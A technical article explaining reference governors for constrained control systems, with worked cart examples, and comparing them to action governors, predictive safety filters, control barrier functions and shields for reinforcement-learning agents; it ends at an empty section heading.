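# Reference governors and their relation to AI safety filters

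## What a reference governor does and when engineers use one

A reference governor is an add-on for an automatic control system. It sits between whoever sets a machine's target and the controller that steers the machine towards that target. It changes the target only when following it would push the machine past one of its limits, immediately or later. Engineers have worked on the idea since the late 1980s, first for fighter aircraft and later for car engines, fuel cells, spacecraft and power grids. Safety filters, which check a learning agent's actions before they take effect, use much the same logic.

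### Closed loops, commands and constraints

In a truck with electronically controlled steering, the driver turns the steering wheel to request a certain angle of the front wheels. A controller measures the actual angle, compares it with the requested angle and runs a motor until the two agree. Engineers call the machine and its controller together a closed loop, because the controller acts on the machine and the measurement feeds back into the controller. The angle the driver asks for is the requested command, written *r*. Control engineers also call it the reference, hence the name reference governor.

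A constraint is a limit that must hold at every moment. For the truck, the important constraint is on how the weight is distributed between the left and right wheels. Bencatel, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference Governor Strategies for Vehicle Rollover Avoidance*, measure this with the load transfer ratio, which is the load on the right-hand wheels minus the load on the left-hand wheels, divided by the weight of the vehicle. The ratio is zero when the load is even, and plus or minus one when the wheels on one side carry all of it and the others are about to leave the road. The constraint keeps the ratio within a range somewhat narrower than minus one to one.

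A gentle lane change barely moves the ratio, but a hard turn of the wheel at motorway speed can roll the truck. In both cases, the steering controller brings the front wheels to the requested angle quickly and accurately, without taking the load on the wheels into account. The governor must act before the ratio reaches its limit, because the body keeps rolling for a moment after the wheels have turned. It therefore uses a model to predict, from the requested angle and the truck's current motion, what would happen if the driver held that angle. If the ratio would stay inside its band, the governor passes the angle on. Otherwise, it passes on a nearby angle that is safe. The angle sent to the controller is called the applied command, written *v*.

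An example from Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano (2014), *Reference and Command Governors*, shows why the size of the requested move matters. The system is equivalent to a cart on a frictionless track, with limits of 0.1 on both its speed and the motor's push. The controller computes the push as 0.917 times the remaining distance, minus 1.636 times the speed. If the cart starts at rest and must move 0.5, the first push is about 0.46, more than four times the limit, and the speed then climbs to about 0.2, twice the limit. Because the loop is linear, a move of 0.1 reduces both in proportion, to a push of about 0.09 and a top speed of about 0.04, which are within the limits.

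Weakening the controller until a move of 0.5 fits inside the limits would also make every small move sluggish. A governor in front of the controller passes the small command through unchanged and applies the large one gradually. The applied command still reaches 0.5 in finite time.

In *Protecting Systems from Violating Constraints Using Reference Governors*, Kolmanovsky and Li simulate a spacecraft with a flexible appendage and a deliberately aggressive controller. Their gains imply that a one-radian turn from rest starts with a turning moment of about 7.6, roughly 15 times the limit of 0.5. The appendage also bends too far. Their governor replaces the sudden jumps in the command with ramps, which keeps the spacecraft within all its limits.

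Some limits are physical, as when a motor or an aircraft fin cannot go any further. Engineers then say that the actuator saturates. Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, explain why engineers must design for such limits even though the hardware enforces them. Many controllers add up the error over time, and while the actuator is stuck at its limit the sum keeps growing, so the machine later overshoots badly. When several actuators work together, each one clips separately and the combined push points in the wrong direction. The problem is worst for machines that are unstable without their controller, such as some fighter aircraft, because a large enough command can destroy their stability altogether.

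### Redesign the controller or add a governor

Kolmanovsky and Li describe a common situation in which an engineer has a working controller and must now make it respect limits. For example, the customer may want more agility, or the machine may have become smaller, so the old margins are gone.

One solution is to replace the controller with a model predictive controller. At every time step, this controller uses a model of the machine to search for the sequence of future control signals that makes the machine follow the command most closely without breaking a constraint. It applies the first signal in that sequence, measures the machine again and repeats the calculation.

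The other way is to keep the old controller and put a governor in front of it. The redesign performs better, as researchers on governors acknowledge. In *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints*, Garone and Nicotra (2014) call the add-on approach the less performing of the two. A model predictive controller can use any control signal the actuator allows, while a governor can only change the target, and the existing controller determines the rest.

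Engineers choose a governor mostly for practical reasons. *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016), the standard survey of the field, lists computing effort, tuning, stability, robustness and certification as concerns when redesigning a controller. If the existing controller already deals with these, replacing it means doing that work again. Adding a governor leaves the system's behaviour unchanged for every command that was already safe, and engineers can keep using what they know about the old controller. Garone and colleagues find that governors have worked best on machines that move fast, carry small computers and have to operate right up to their limits.

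Reference governors and model predictive controllers also overlap. A governor can be described as a model predictive controller that plans a single command, and in practice model predictive controllers often set targets for simpler controllers below them. Engineers can also use the two together. Garone and colleagues describe a machine tool in which a fast stage with a short reach rides on a slow stage with a long one. The governor selects how many points of the cutting pattern to process in the next period, and a model predictive controller moves the slow stage. All the constraints hold even though this controller looks only one step ahead.

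An even simpler add-on is a low-pass filter, which smooths every sudden jump in the command into a gradual curve. If it is tuned to be slow enough, the truck will never roll. But a plain low-pass filter takes the same time over every change, whatever its size. After three time constants it has delivered 95% of the jump, whether that jump is a one-degree correction or a violent swerve. Since the engineer must tune it for the swerve, the truck responds slowly at every bend. The filtered command also gets closer to the requested one without ever quite reaching it. A governor passes on a safe command unchanged, and when it does intervene, it can let the speed or the load stay right at its limit, which Garone and colleagues say a simple filter usually cannot achieve.

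One advantage of the filter is that, unlike an ordinary governor, it needs no measurement of the system's state. Kolmanovsky and Li tested a filter on a simulated system that becomes unstable after some large commands. With a time constant of half a second, which they found by trial and error, the filter kept the system stable and the overshoot within its limit. But they write that it "unnecessarily slows down system response", most visibly when the command steps down. A filter may be the sensible choice where good measurements are missing. So may a governor that runs without measurements, though such governors are more conservative and handle large disturbances poorly.

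### How the governors developed

The name goes back at least to a 1988 report by Kapasouris and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their governor ran in continuous time and controlled how fast the applied command could move towards the requested one. When the aircraft was well clear of any future saturation, there was no speed limit and the two commands were equal. When it was at the edge, the governor let the applied command move only as fast as it could without causing saturation. The governor could always hold the command constant. Kapasouris and colleagues simulated this on an approximate model of the AFTI-16, an experimental fighter aircraft.

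Kapasouris and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the method. It needed measurements of the aircraft's whole state. Because the governor sat outside the loop, it could not control disturbances such as gusts, and some disturbance could always saturate the actuators. Their remedy was to give the governor an artificially tight limit to keep part of the actuators' range in reserve. A larger reserve lets the aircraft absorb larger disturbances but limits how much it can respond to the pilot.

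Elmer Gilbert, Ilya Kolmanovsky and Kok Tin Tan moved the idea to discrete time, in papers that the survey dates to 1994 and 1995. A discrete-time governor updates the command at regular ticks, which is easier to implement. Their first version multiplied the requested command by a factor between zero and one, making the factor as large as safety allowed. This simple rule did not tie each command to the previous one, so the applied command could oscillate. Researchers replaced it with a version that starts from the last applied command and moves as far towards the request as it safely can. Garone and colleagues stress that, with this version, the applied command reaches the request in finite time if the request stays constant and lies strictly within the limits. From then on, the governor is inactive and the original controller performs as its designers intended.

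That governor moves along a straight line between the old command and the new one. This is enough for a machine that takes a single command, but when a machine takes several at once, a limit that affects one can hold back the others too. Alberto Bemporad, Alessandro Casavola and Edoardo Mosca proposed the command governor in 1997. It searches all admissible commands for the one closest to the request, so it can respond faster, but it has to solve a larger optimisation problem at every time step. In 2011 Gilbert and Chong-Jin Ong proposed the extended command governor, which adds to the constant command a correction that fades over time. It can keep the machine within its limits from more starting states, but it needs even more computation.

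Garone and Nicotra removed the optimisation instead. Their explicit reference governor uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the machine is from rest at its current target and never grows while the target is fixed. For each target, they compute how large this measure can get before the machine could break a constraint. A formula then changes the applied command quickly when the measure is far below that limit and slowly when it is close. Like the 1988 governor, this one works in continuous time and sets the speed of the command, but the onboard computer now only has to evaluate a formula.

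### A fuel cell and a vehicle close to rolling over

A car's fuel cell is a good test of whether a reference governor can run on cheap hardware. In *Constraint Handling in a Fuel Cell System*, Vahidi, Kolmanovsky and Stefanopoulou (2007) studied a 75-kilowatt cell supplied with air by a compressor. The cell uses oxygen as soon as the car draws current, but the compressor and pipes limit how fast fresh air arrives. A sudden demand for power can therefore starve the cell of oxygen, which lowers its voltage and can permanently damage it. A sudden drop in demand can push the compressor into surge, where the airflow swings wildly and may reverse.

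Here the requested command is the current the car demands. The governor reduces it only as much as needed to keep the compressor in its working range and the oxygen supply at no less than 1.9 times what the fuel cell consumes (the normal ratio is 2). A fixed filter could also do this, but Vahidi and colleagues argue that it would slow the cell's response even to small changes in demand.

They ran their governor on a real-time simulation platform. According to the survey, on a production microcontroller it needs 1.3 milliseconds of computing in every 10-millisecond cycle and 4 kilobytes of read-only memory. Kolmanovsky and colleagues report that, to reach those figures, the designers cut the number of inequalities the governor checks from 325 to 62, which reduced the arithmetic from 10,100 operations to 1,650. The shorter list is more cautious, so the governor sometimes holds back current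 that the cell could have delivered.

In a 2009 study, Kolmanovsky, Gilbert and Eric Tseng applied governors to a vehicle's steering and brakes to prevent rollover, and tested what happens when the model inside the governor is wrong. They built an extended command governor on a model of the vehicle at 22.5 metres per second (81 km/h), then ran the manoeuvre at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Without the governor, the load transfer ratio exceeded its limits at that speed. They report that the scheme was robust to the mismatch and that the governors changed the vehicle's path only slightly.

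Tolerating a speed error of one third is a respectable result, but the test was fairly mild. The vehicle in it was itself a linear model, and real tyres behave very differently at the steering angles where vehicles roll over. In a detailed nonlinear simulation, Bencatel and colleagues found that the simpler design restricted the driver too much. They had to compute separate limits for five steering angles between 0 and 130 degrees, switch between them as the driver steered, and correct each prediction by the gap between the model and the vehicle's current behaviour. With these changes, the governor avoided rollover in simulation and adjusted the driver's steering only at very high angles.

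## How to build a reference governor, and how it fails

To build a reference governor, an engineer models the closed loop, computes offline which commands are safe from which states, and programs a rule that picks the best safe command at every time step.

### The model and the admissible set

The standard design uses a linear model in discrete time:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B v(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D v(t)

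Here *x* is the state, the numbers (such as position and speed) that determine what the loop will do next under a given command. The output *y* contains every quantity that has a limit, and is constrained to stay in a set *Y* at every step. Because the closed loop includes the controller, *y* can include the motor's push. The matrix *D* captures the immediate effect of a new command on quantities like the push.

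Garone and colleagues use the cart from the previous section, with slightly more damping. At each step the position x1 gains 0.1·x2 and the speed x2 gains 0.1·u, where the push is u = 0.9170(v − x1) − 1.6821·x2. Substituting the controller into the cart's equations gives the closed loop:

x1(t+1) = x1 + 0.1·x2

x2(t+1) = −0.0917·x1 + 0.8318·x2 + 0.0917·v

The limits of 0.1 on push and speed still apply, and the position must now stay between −1 and 1.

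The next step is to compute the admissible set. A pair of command and state belongs to it if the machine, starting from that state with that command held for ever, never breaks a constraint. For a linear model, the output *k* steps ahead under a held command is

y(k) = C Aᵏ x + [C (I − A)⁻¹ (I − Aᵏ) B + D] v

where *I* is the identity matrix. This is linear in *v* and *x*, so if the limits are linear too, every future step contributes a few linear inequalities. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many future steps.

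The engineer solves this by admitting only commands whose steady-state output, the value at which *y* finally settles, lies inside the limits by a small margin ε. Because the loop is stable, after some number of steps every predicted output stays within ε of its steady state. It can then no longer break a limit, so later checks are redundant. Without the margin, the output could settle exactly on a limit while oscillating across it by ever smaller amounts, and no finite number of checks would cover every case. The argument also requires that *Y* be bounded and that the whole state be recoverable from the outputs over time.

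The engineer adds the inequalities one future step at a time. For each new inequality, the engineer solves a linear program to check whether any pair that satisfies all the earlier ones could still violate it. When no pair can violate any of the inequalities from a new step, the list is complete. A smaller ε permits commands closer to the limits but makes the list longer.

### The rule for choosing the command

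In symbols, the governor's move from the last applied command towards the request is:

v(t) = v(t−1) + κ (r(t) − v(t−1))

The governor uses the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the pair (v(t), x(t)) is admissible. With κ = 1 the request passes through unchanged, and with κ = 0 the command stays at its previous value. Finding κ takes very little computation because, once the current state is known, κ is the only unknown in each inequality. Each inequality either sets an upper limit on κ or has no effect, and the governor uses the lowest limit.

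The command governor instead picks the admissible *v* that minimises

(v − r)ᵀ Q (v − r)

which is the squared distance to the request, with a matrix *Q* that weights some commands more heavily than others. With a single command, as on the cart, both rules give the same answer.

Suppose the cart is at rest at position 0, the last command was 0 and the request is 0.5. Without a governor, the first push would be 0.4585, as in the earlier example.

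With the governor, the first push is 0.9170·*v*, which must not exceed 0.1, so *v* can be at most 0.1091. Holding that command would break no limit later, because the push then falls and the speed stays low. So κ = 0.1091/0.5 = 0.218. At the next step, the cart has a speed of 0.01 but has not yet moved. The push is now 0.9170·*v* − 0.0168, so *v* can rise to 0.1274. It moves 0.0183 of the remaining 0.3909, so κ = 0.047. One step later, the position is 0.001 and the speed is 0.02, and the same calculation gives *v* = 0.1467.

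| Step | Position | Speed | Applied command | κ | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.218 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.127 | 0.047 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.147 | 0.052 | 0.1 |

For the first seven commands, only the push limit matters. At the eighth, the cart is at 0.021 with a speed of 0.07, still well below the speed limit. A check of the present push alone would allow a command of 0.258. But if the governor held that command, the speed would reach 0.1007 six steps later, which is over the limit. The admissible set includes the speed limit at that future step, so the governor passes about 0.256 instead.

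### Why holding the last command is safe

A command is admissible if holding it forever keeps the machine within its limits at every future step. If the governor applied an admissible command at the last step, that command is still admissible from the new state, because the rest of a safe path is also safe. The governor can therefore always fall back on κ = 0, which keeps the old command. This property is called recursive feasibility, and it means the governor will always have a safe choice if its first command was admissible. On the cart, holding 0.109 at the second step would reduce the push from 0.1 to 0.083.

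The argument still holds with a shortened list of inequalities, like the one in the fuel-cell governor. The old command may fail the shorter list, but it still belongs to the full admissible set, so holding it is safe.

Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, use this to make the command governor practical on weak computers. Their governor accepts a rough answer from the optimiser only if it is admissible and passes a distance test. The squared distance from the old command to the request must be at least the squared distance from the old command to the new one plus the squared distance from the new one to the request. Otherwise the governor holds the old command.

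A governor that never changed its command would be safe but useless, so the applied command should also reach the request. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky, 2026) states the classical result for the command governor, which is that the applied command equals the request after a finite number of steps if certain conditions hold. The theorem does not give that number. The loop must be stable, and its outputs must reveal its state. The limits must form a bounded region with flat faces and zero strictly inside. An admissible command must exist at the start. The request must stay constant, and its steady state must lie inside the limits by the margin.

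Garone and Kolmanovsky explain why the applied command eventually reaches the request. The governor can always hold the current command, so the applied command never has to move away from the request. They show that its moves must shrink towards zero, which lets the machine settle close to the steady state for its current command. Near that steady state, the margin leaves room for another move of at least some fixed size. The moves cannot shrink to zero and also stay above a fixed size, so the command must arrive at some point. If the request is inadmissible, the command governor stops at the closest admissible command.

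### Five preconditions

These guarantees depend on five conditions.

**The closed loop must be stable.** If the machine drifts away under a constant command, the governor can't keep it safe by holding the command. In that case, the output keeps growing after the command stops changing, and the remedy is to fix the controller first.

Some loops are stable only from certain starting states. Kolmanovsky and Li simulated one that becomes unstable if it starts at −4 and receives a command of 2.56, although it is stable under the same command from nearby states. They simulated many combinations of command and starting state for 30 seconds and marked those that settled without too much overshoot. They built a safe set from four blocks well inside the marked region. With a governor using this set, the loop stayed stable and followed its commands. Garone and Nicotra suggest adding the region of stable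 starting states as another constraint if the engineer already knows it.

**The model must be accurate.** If the real cart pushed 10% harder than its model predicts, the first command of 0.109 would produce a push of 0.11 and break the limit immediately. Such errors appear as violations right after the governor approves a command, or as a persistent gap between predicted and measured outputs.

If the error or disturbance has a known bound, the engineer computes the most it could change each future output and subtracts that from the limits. Suppose disturbances can change the cart's speed by up to 0.001 at every step. The worst sequence of them eventually shifts the push by about 0.014, so predictions far ahead must keep the push below about 0.086. The total shift stays finite because the effect of each disturbance dies out in a stable loop. Recursive feasibility and convergence still hold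 as long as some admissible commands remain. On the cart, none remain once the disturbances exceed about 0.0074 per step.

Some disturbances have no bound. The usual Gaussian model of noise, for example, makes very large values rare but always possible. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) explains that constraints then generally cannot hold with certainty, so the engineer can only require them to hold with a chosen probability at each step. Kolmanovsky and Li note that the governor will sometimes find no command that meets even this requirement. It then keeps the previous command, which preserves the required probability under suitable starting conditions. Because the guarantee applies to each step separately, a 99% guarantee still allows an average of ten violations in a thousand steps.

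**The governor needs an accurate estimate of the state.** Suppose the cart's true speed at the second step is 0.01, but the governor's estimate is 0.02. The governor would then pass a command of 0.146, and the controller, which uses the true speed, would apply a push of 0.117. From outside, this looks the same as a bad model. The engineer can tell the two apart by running the model from an independent measurement of the state.

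When some of the state is unmeasured, an observer, a program with a known error bound, can estimate the state from the available measurements. The engineer then tightens the limits to allow for that error, much as for disturbances. If the unmeasured part of the state reacts quickly and settles by itself, the governor can leave that part out by also limiting how far the command moves in one step.

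**The constraints must be stated correctly.** A governor protects only the quantities in *y*. If the engineer leaves out a quantity that matters, the machine can break even if every check passes. Listing all the constraints is a large job. For an aircraft gas turbine, Kolmanovsky and Li list limits on compressor surge, overspeed, temperature, flame-out and the range and speed of the actuators. They say that the software protecting these limits is in many ways more extensive than the software controlling thrust.

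The system can also violate a limit between two time steps if the model predicts outputs only at those steps. Kolmanovsky and Li avoided this in their simulated example by building the safe set from continuous-time simulations. If the system cannot meet all the limits at once, the engineer can rank the less important ones and let the governor relax them in order.

The usual theory also assumes that the permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. The free space among buildings is not convex, so the straight line from a drone to its target may run through a wall. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky divide the free space into convex blocks and compute admissible sets that bridge neighbouring blocks. Their governor keeps the safety and finite-time guarantees, under conditions on how the blocks connect.

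**The starting state must be admissible.** A cart at position 0.97 moving at 0.1 breaks no limit, but even at full braking it needs a distance of about 0.05 to stop, so it will pass the limit at 1 whatever the command. The simplest remedy is to switch the governor on while the machine is at rest under a command known to be safe.

The κ rule needs an admissible first command, while a command governor can find one if it exists. A command governor can therefore also recover when a shock makes the old command inadmissible. Garone and Kolmanovsky caution that this is not always an advantage, because erratic jumps in the command may be worse than waiting. If the controller has an internal memory, such as a running sum of past errors, the governor can also reset it. Kolmanovsky and Li report that resetting it greatly enlarged the set of states from which a gas turbine model could recover.

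### Nonlinear machines

For a nonlinear machine there is usually no finite list of linear inequalities, but the κ rule still works if the governor can check a command another way, such as by simulating the machine. The governor tries κ = 1, runs the model forward with that command held, and looks for violations. If it finds any, it searches for the largest κ that passes, typically by repeatedly halving the interval. The simulation must run long enough that no violation can occur afterwards.

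The other way uses a Lyapunov function, as the explicit reference governor does. The κ rule then accepts a command only if the function's current value is below the safe maximum for that command. This needs no simulation, but it usually makes the governor more conservative.

*Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (Nakano, Garone and Notomista, 2026) extends the explicit governor. It combines all the safety margins into one function and derives a formula for the command speed closest to the preferred one that keeps this function non-negative. The condition comes from control barrier functions, but the paper also proves that a permitted choice always exists, which ordinary versions of that method cannot guarantee. When the command stands still, the Lyapunov function cannot grow, so no margin can shrink and a speed of zero is always allowed.

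Nonlinear machines with disturbances are harder, because the governor cannot simulate every possible disturbance. Ossareh, Shayne and Chevalier (2025), in *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor*, sample them instead. On a model of a car's fuel cell, their governor simulates up to 8,192 random disturbance sequences with each of 32 values of κ, or about 262,000 simulations per update. It then takes the largest κ that passes in every sampled scenario. Running the simulations in parallel on a graphics card was up to a thousand times faster than running them one after another.

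On consumer hardware, Ossareh and colleagues could update the command every 50 milliseconds with 512 scenarios, or every 100 milliseconds with 1,024. That is fast enough for many machines but slower than the 10-millisecond step of their own model. The governor kept the oxygen supply above its limit in simulation. But a finite sample of scenarios can miss the worst case, and the researchers have not yet proved that a safe command will continue to exist, even with high probability.

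### When the model changes or is missing

The proof that holding the previous command is safe assumes that the model stays the same. Adaptive controllers break this assumption because they re-estimate the model while the machine runs. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, point out that a command that was safe under the previous model may be unsafe under the new one. Holding it is then no longer guaranteed to be safe. The κ rule may also be unable to reach a safe command, because it can only move between the old command and the request, and the safe commands may lie in the other direction.

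Their governor searches a range of commands instead. If none passes the check, it chooses one mainly to minimise the total predicted violation, with a slight preference for commands near the request. They tested it in three simulations, including a fluid-like system with 100 state variables, of which the governor had access to seven. In two of the three, no command passed the check during some periods, but the measured output still stayed within its limit. Oveissi and Goel prove no guarantees, so their governor is best seen as a sensible way to limit violations when the usual fallback is unavailable.

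A learning reference governor can start without a model and still guarantee safety, but it needs other knowledge. *Safe Learning Reference Governor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes one designed for fuel trucks, where liquid sloshing in a half-full tank makes rollover hard to predict. It compares *d*, the distance between the current steady-state output and the nearest limit, with *D*, the furthest the output would stray from that steady state after a given change of command. The change is safe if *D* is no larger than *d*.

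*D* is unknown, but the governor has a bound *L* on how quickly *D* can change. In the simplest case this is a Lipschitz bound, which means that the values of *D* in two experiments differ by at most *L* times the difference between the experiments. Suppose *d* is 1, *L* is 2 and the machine is at rest. With no data, *D* could be as large as twice the change of command, so the governor allows a change of at most 0.5. If it applies this change and measures a *D* of 0.3, then next time, from the same starting point, it can allow 0.85, because 0.3 + 2 × 0.35 = 1. Each experiment can relax the governor further without breaking a constraint.

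Besides *L*, the engineer must know the distance to the limits at each steady state, how long the machine takes to settle, and a safe starting state. The engineer can find the steady-state distances through preliminary experiments. The bound *L* is harder to estimate, because an estimate from a limited set of experiments may be too low, in which case the safety proof no longer applies. It is better to overestimate *L*, since that only slows the learning.

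Liu and colleagues prove that the constraints hold during and after learning, and that the engineer can stop learning at any time. They tested the governor on a simulated truck. They warn that storing the results in a neural network, as they did in related work, may void the strict guarantee because the network only approximates the data.

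## From correcting commands to correcting a learning agent's actions

A reference governor predicts what a closed loop will do if the command is held constant, so it needs a controller that stays the same. On the cart, the gains 0.9170 and 1.6821 are part of the closed-loop matrices, and every inequality in the admissible set depends on them. An engineer who changes a gain must recompute the set.

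In reinforcement learning, the controller changes as it learns. A program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to collect more reward. It also tries some actions at random to find better ones. Early in training, the policy may not stabilise the machine, in which case holding a command constant does not keep the machine safe.

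One way round this is to keep a fixed controller and let the agent choose only the commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that earlier combinations of reference governors and reinforcement learning could train only a high-level planner, because a fixed controller had to stabilise the machine. The learning reference governor has the same restriction, since it learns how far the command may move but leaves control of the machine to an existing controller. If the agent is to control the machine itself, the correction has to be applied to the agent's actions.

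### The action governor

Li, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints*, put the correction there. Their action governor sits between the controller and the machine. At every step it receives a proposed action *p* and applies the action *u* that minimises

(u − p)ᵀ S (u − p)

subject to u ∈ U and A x + B u ∈ X_safe

Here *U* is the range of actions the machine allows, and *S* weights some parts of the action more heavily than others. The matrices *A* and *B* now describe the machine without its controller. The safe set *X_safe* contains every state from which some sequence of allowed actions avoids a violation forever.

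The engineer computes the safe set offline, working backwards from the forbidden states. Each pass enlarges the forbidden region by adding every state from which all allowed actions lead into it. The states that are never added form the safe set. In practice the engineer stops after a finite number of passes, and Li and colleagues give conditions under which further passes would not change the result. From any state in the safe set, at least one allowed action keeps the system in the set, so the optimisation always has a solution. This is the same recursive feasibility that a reference governor has, but it does not depend on holding a command.

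The paper lists three differences between an action governor and a reference governor. An action governor changes the controller's output, while a reference governor changes its input. An action governor may correct each future action differently, whereas a reference governor assumes one constant command over the whole prediction, so more states count as safe with an action governor. Finally, an action governor requires only the machine's model to be linear and unchanging, so the controller can be nonlinear and can change while it runs.

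In the cart example, the second difference lets the cart reach its top speed three steps sooner under the action governor. At the first step, the controller proposes a push of 0.4585 and the action governor cuts it to 0.1. The reference governor produced the same push by lowering the command from 0.5 to 0.109. The two methods agree for seven steps. At the eighth, the reference governor starts to hold back because of the speed limit, so the push fades and the cart doesn't reach its top speed of 0.1 until step 13. The action governor keeps pushing at 0.1, because it can still stop pushing at a later step, and the cart reaches top speed at step 10. From then on, the action governor replaces the proposed push of about 0.25 with zero, and the cart coasts at the limit.

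Li and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of one car following another. The following car starts 18 metres behind and closes at 4 metres per second. It must stay at least 2 metres away and keep its acceleration between −2 and 2 metres per second squared. Both methods kept the car within these limits, but the action governor brought it to its target distance of 2.5 metres sooner.

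The extra freedom has drawbacks. The paper's theorems guarantee that the machine stays safe, but not that it reaches its target, which is now the controller's responsibility. Avoiding an obstacle also makes the safe set non-convex, so the online problem involves yes-or-no choices about which side of each boundary to stay on. Another method requires less computation but needs a fallback controller, such as automatic emergency braking. It searches the line between the proposed action and the fallback action for the safe action closest to the proposal, halving the interval at each step. A nonlinear reference governor searches for κ in the same way.

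*Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds the safe set directly from a reference governor's admissible set. In its linear design, a state is safe if at least one command is admissible from it. The engineer designs a simple stabilising controller to compute this set, but the agent does not have to use that controller. In the paper's general scheme, if no corrected action can be found, the machine switches to the simple controller with an admissible command. The safe set is easier to compute than the one from 2020, but the linear method handles only convex constraints.

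### What safety filters have in common

The action governor is one kind of safety filter. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) describes an ideal filter that would keep the machine within its limits forever while making the smallest total change to the desired actions. Such a filter usually can't be built, because the agent's later desired actions aren't known in advance. Practical filters therefore correct one action at a time, and they have three parts. A monitor checks whether the proposed action is safe, a fallback provides an action known to be safe, and an intervention rule determines what to apply when the check fails.

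The intervention rule also affects the control signal. Wabersich and colleagues simulate an inverted pendulum with a filter that switches entirely to a backup controller at the edge of its safe set. The pendulum stays within its limits, but the motor's torque chatters as the filter switches rapidly between the two controllers. The safe set also covers only a small part of the permitted region, so the filter intervenes more than necessary.

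**Predictive safety filters** search for a whole plan. In the linear version that Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the filter chooses actions u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

‖p − u(0)‖²

The plan must follow the model, stay within all the limits for *N* steps, and end in a terminal set, a region where the engineer already knows how to keep the machine safe. The filter applies only u(0), then plans again. If the next search finds nothing better, the rest of the old plan is still safe, as long as the model is exact.

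For the cart, the terminal set could be every permitted position with the cart at rest. Stopping from top speed takes ten steps of full braking. A filter that plans only five steps ahead must reserve four of those steps for stopping, so it would never let the cart go faster than 0.04.

**Control barrier functions** replace the plan with a condition on the present action. The engineer finds a function *h* of the state that is non-negative on a safe set, and the filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

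dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the edge quickly while *h* is large, but must slow down as *h* shrinks. For the cart's speed limit in continuous time, take h = 0.1 − speed and α(h) = 2h. The largest permitted push is then 0.06 at a speed of 0.07, and zero at 0.1.

A valid *h* is hard to find. Freire and Nicotra (2024), in *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions*, warn that many practitioners use the constraint itself as *h* and tune α until the results look good. Suppose the engineer does this for the cart's position limit, with h = 1 − position and the same α. At position 0.97 and speed 0.1, *h* is still positive at 0.03, but it is falling at a rate of 0.1 and the condition allows only 0.06. The push changes the speed directly but not the position, so no action can satisfy the condition at that moment, and the filter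 has no solution just as the cart nears its limit.

**Shields** work on models with a finite number of states. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The engineer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and builds a finite model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the agent can always meet the requirement, whatever the environment does. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

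These parts have close counterparts in a reference governor:

| Method | Monitor | Fallback | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference governor | Is this command admissible from this state? | Hold the last command | Move the command as far towards the request as is safe |
| Action governor | Is the next state in the safe set? | An action that keeps the state in the set | Apply the closest safe action |
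| Predictive safety filter | Does a safe plan start with this action? | The rest of the last plan | Apply the first action of the closest safe plan |
| Control barrier function | Does *h* fall too fast? | An action that meets the condition, if *h* is valid | Apply the closest action that meets it |
| Shield | Can the agent still keep to the requirement afterwards? | Another action that wins the game | Remove or replace the unsafe action |

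A reference governor differs from the other methods in the table mainly in its fallback, which takes no computation because the control loop is already stable. The other methods all have to find or store a safe action.

### Is the reference governor a precursor?

Reference governors date from the 1980s, while Wabersich and colleagues date the main kinds of safety filter for continuous machines to the past two decades. This order alone does not mean that these filters developed from reference governors.

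The action governor descends from the reference governor. Kolmanovsky, who helped develop the discrete-time reference governor in the 1990s, is an author of the 2020 paper. That paper cites the standard survey of governors and refers to two reference-governor papers for the properties of its interval-halving method. Fang and colleagues say that the general idea of reference governors inspired the action governor. Li and colleagues credit two other sources for the idea of correcting the controller's output, a scheme for steering trucks and a 2018 paper on supervised reinforcement learning, and they compare their safe set to one from robot navigation.

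The evidence suggests that barrier functions and predictive filters developed in parallel with reference governors. Wabersich and colleagues write that barrier functions, predictive filters and reachability analysis, which computes all the states a machine can get to, developed "relatively independently" of one another. Barrier functions draw on Lyapunov theory, and predictive filters on model predictive control. Their survey mentions reference and command governors only as related methods outside its scope. Freire and Nicotra describe a paper linking governors with barrier functions as one of the few connections between the two literatures. This evidence is indirect, since a survey can overlook an influence and a shortage of links in 2024 doesn't show what the founders had read, but it doesn't support the idea that either method was derived directly from governors.

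Shielding, by contrast, comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Its temporal logic and games against a worst-case environment are tools of that field. The word "shield" also comes from formal verification, where earlier work corrected the outputs of digital systems while they ran. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) distinguishes shields, which engineers compute on finite abstractions, from safety filters, which work directly on the original and often continuous problem.

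So "precursor" is the right word for the action governor. For the others, it is true only in that governors came earlier and solved a similar problem. They share an older mathematical idea called set invariance, which involves finding a set of states that the machine can always stay inside and never letting it leave.

### A governor's margin as a barrier function

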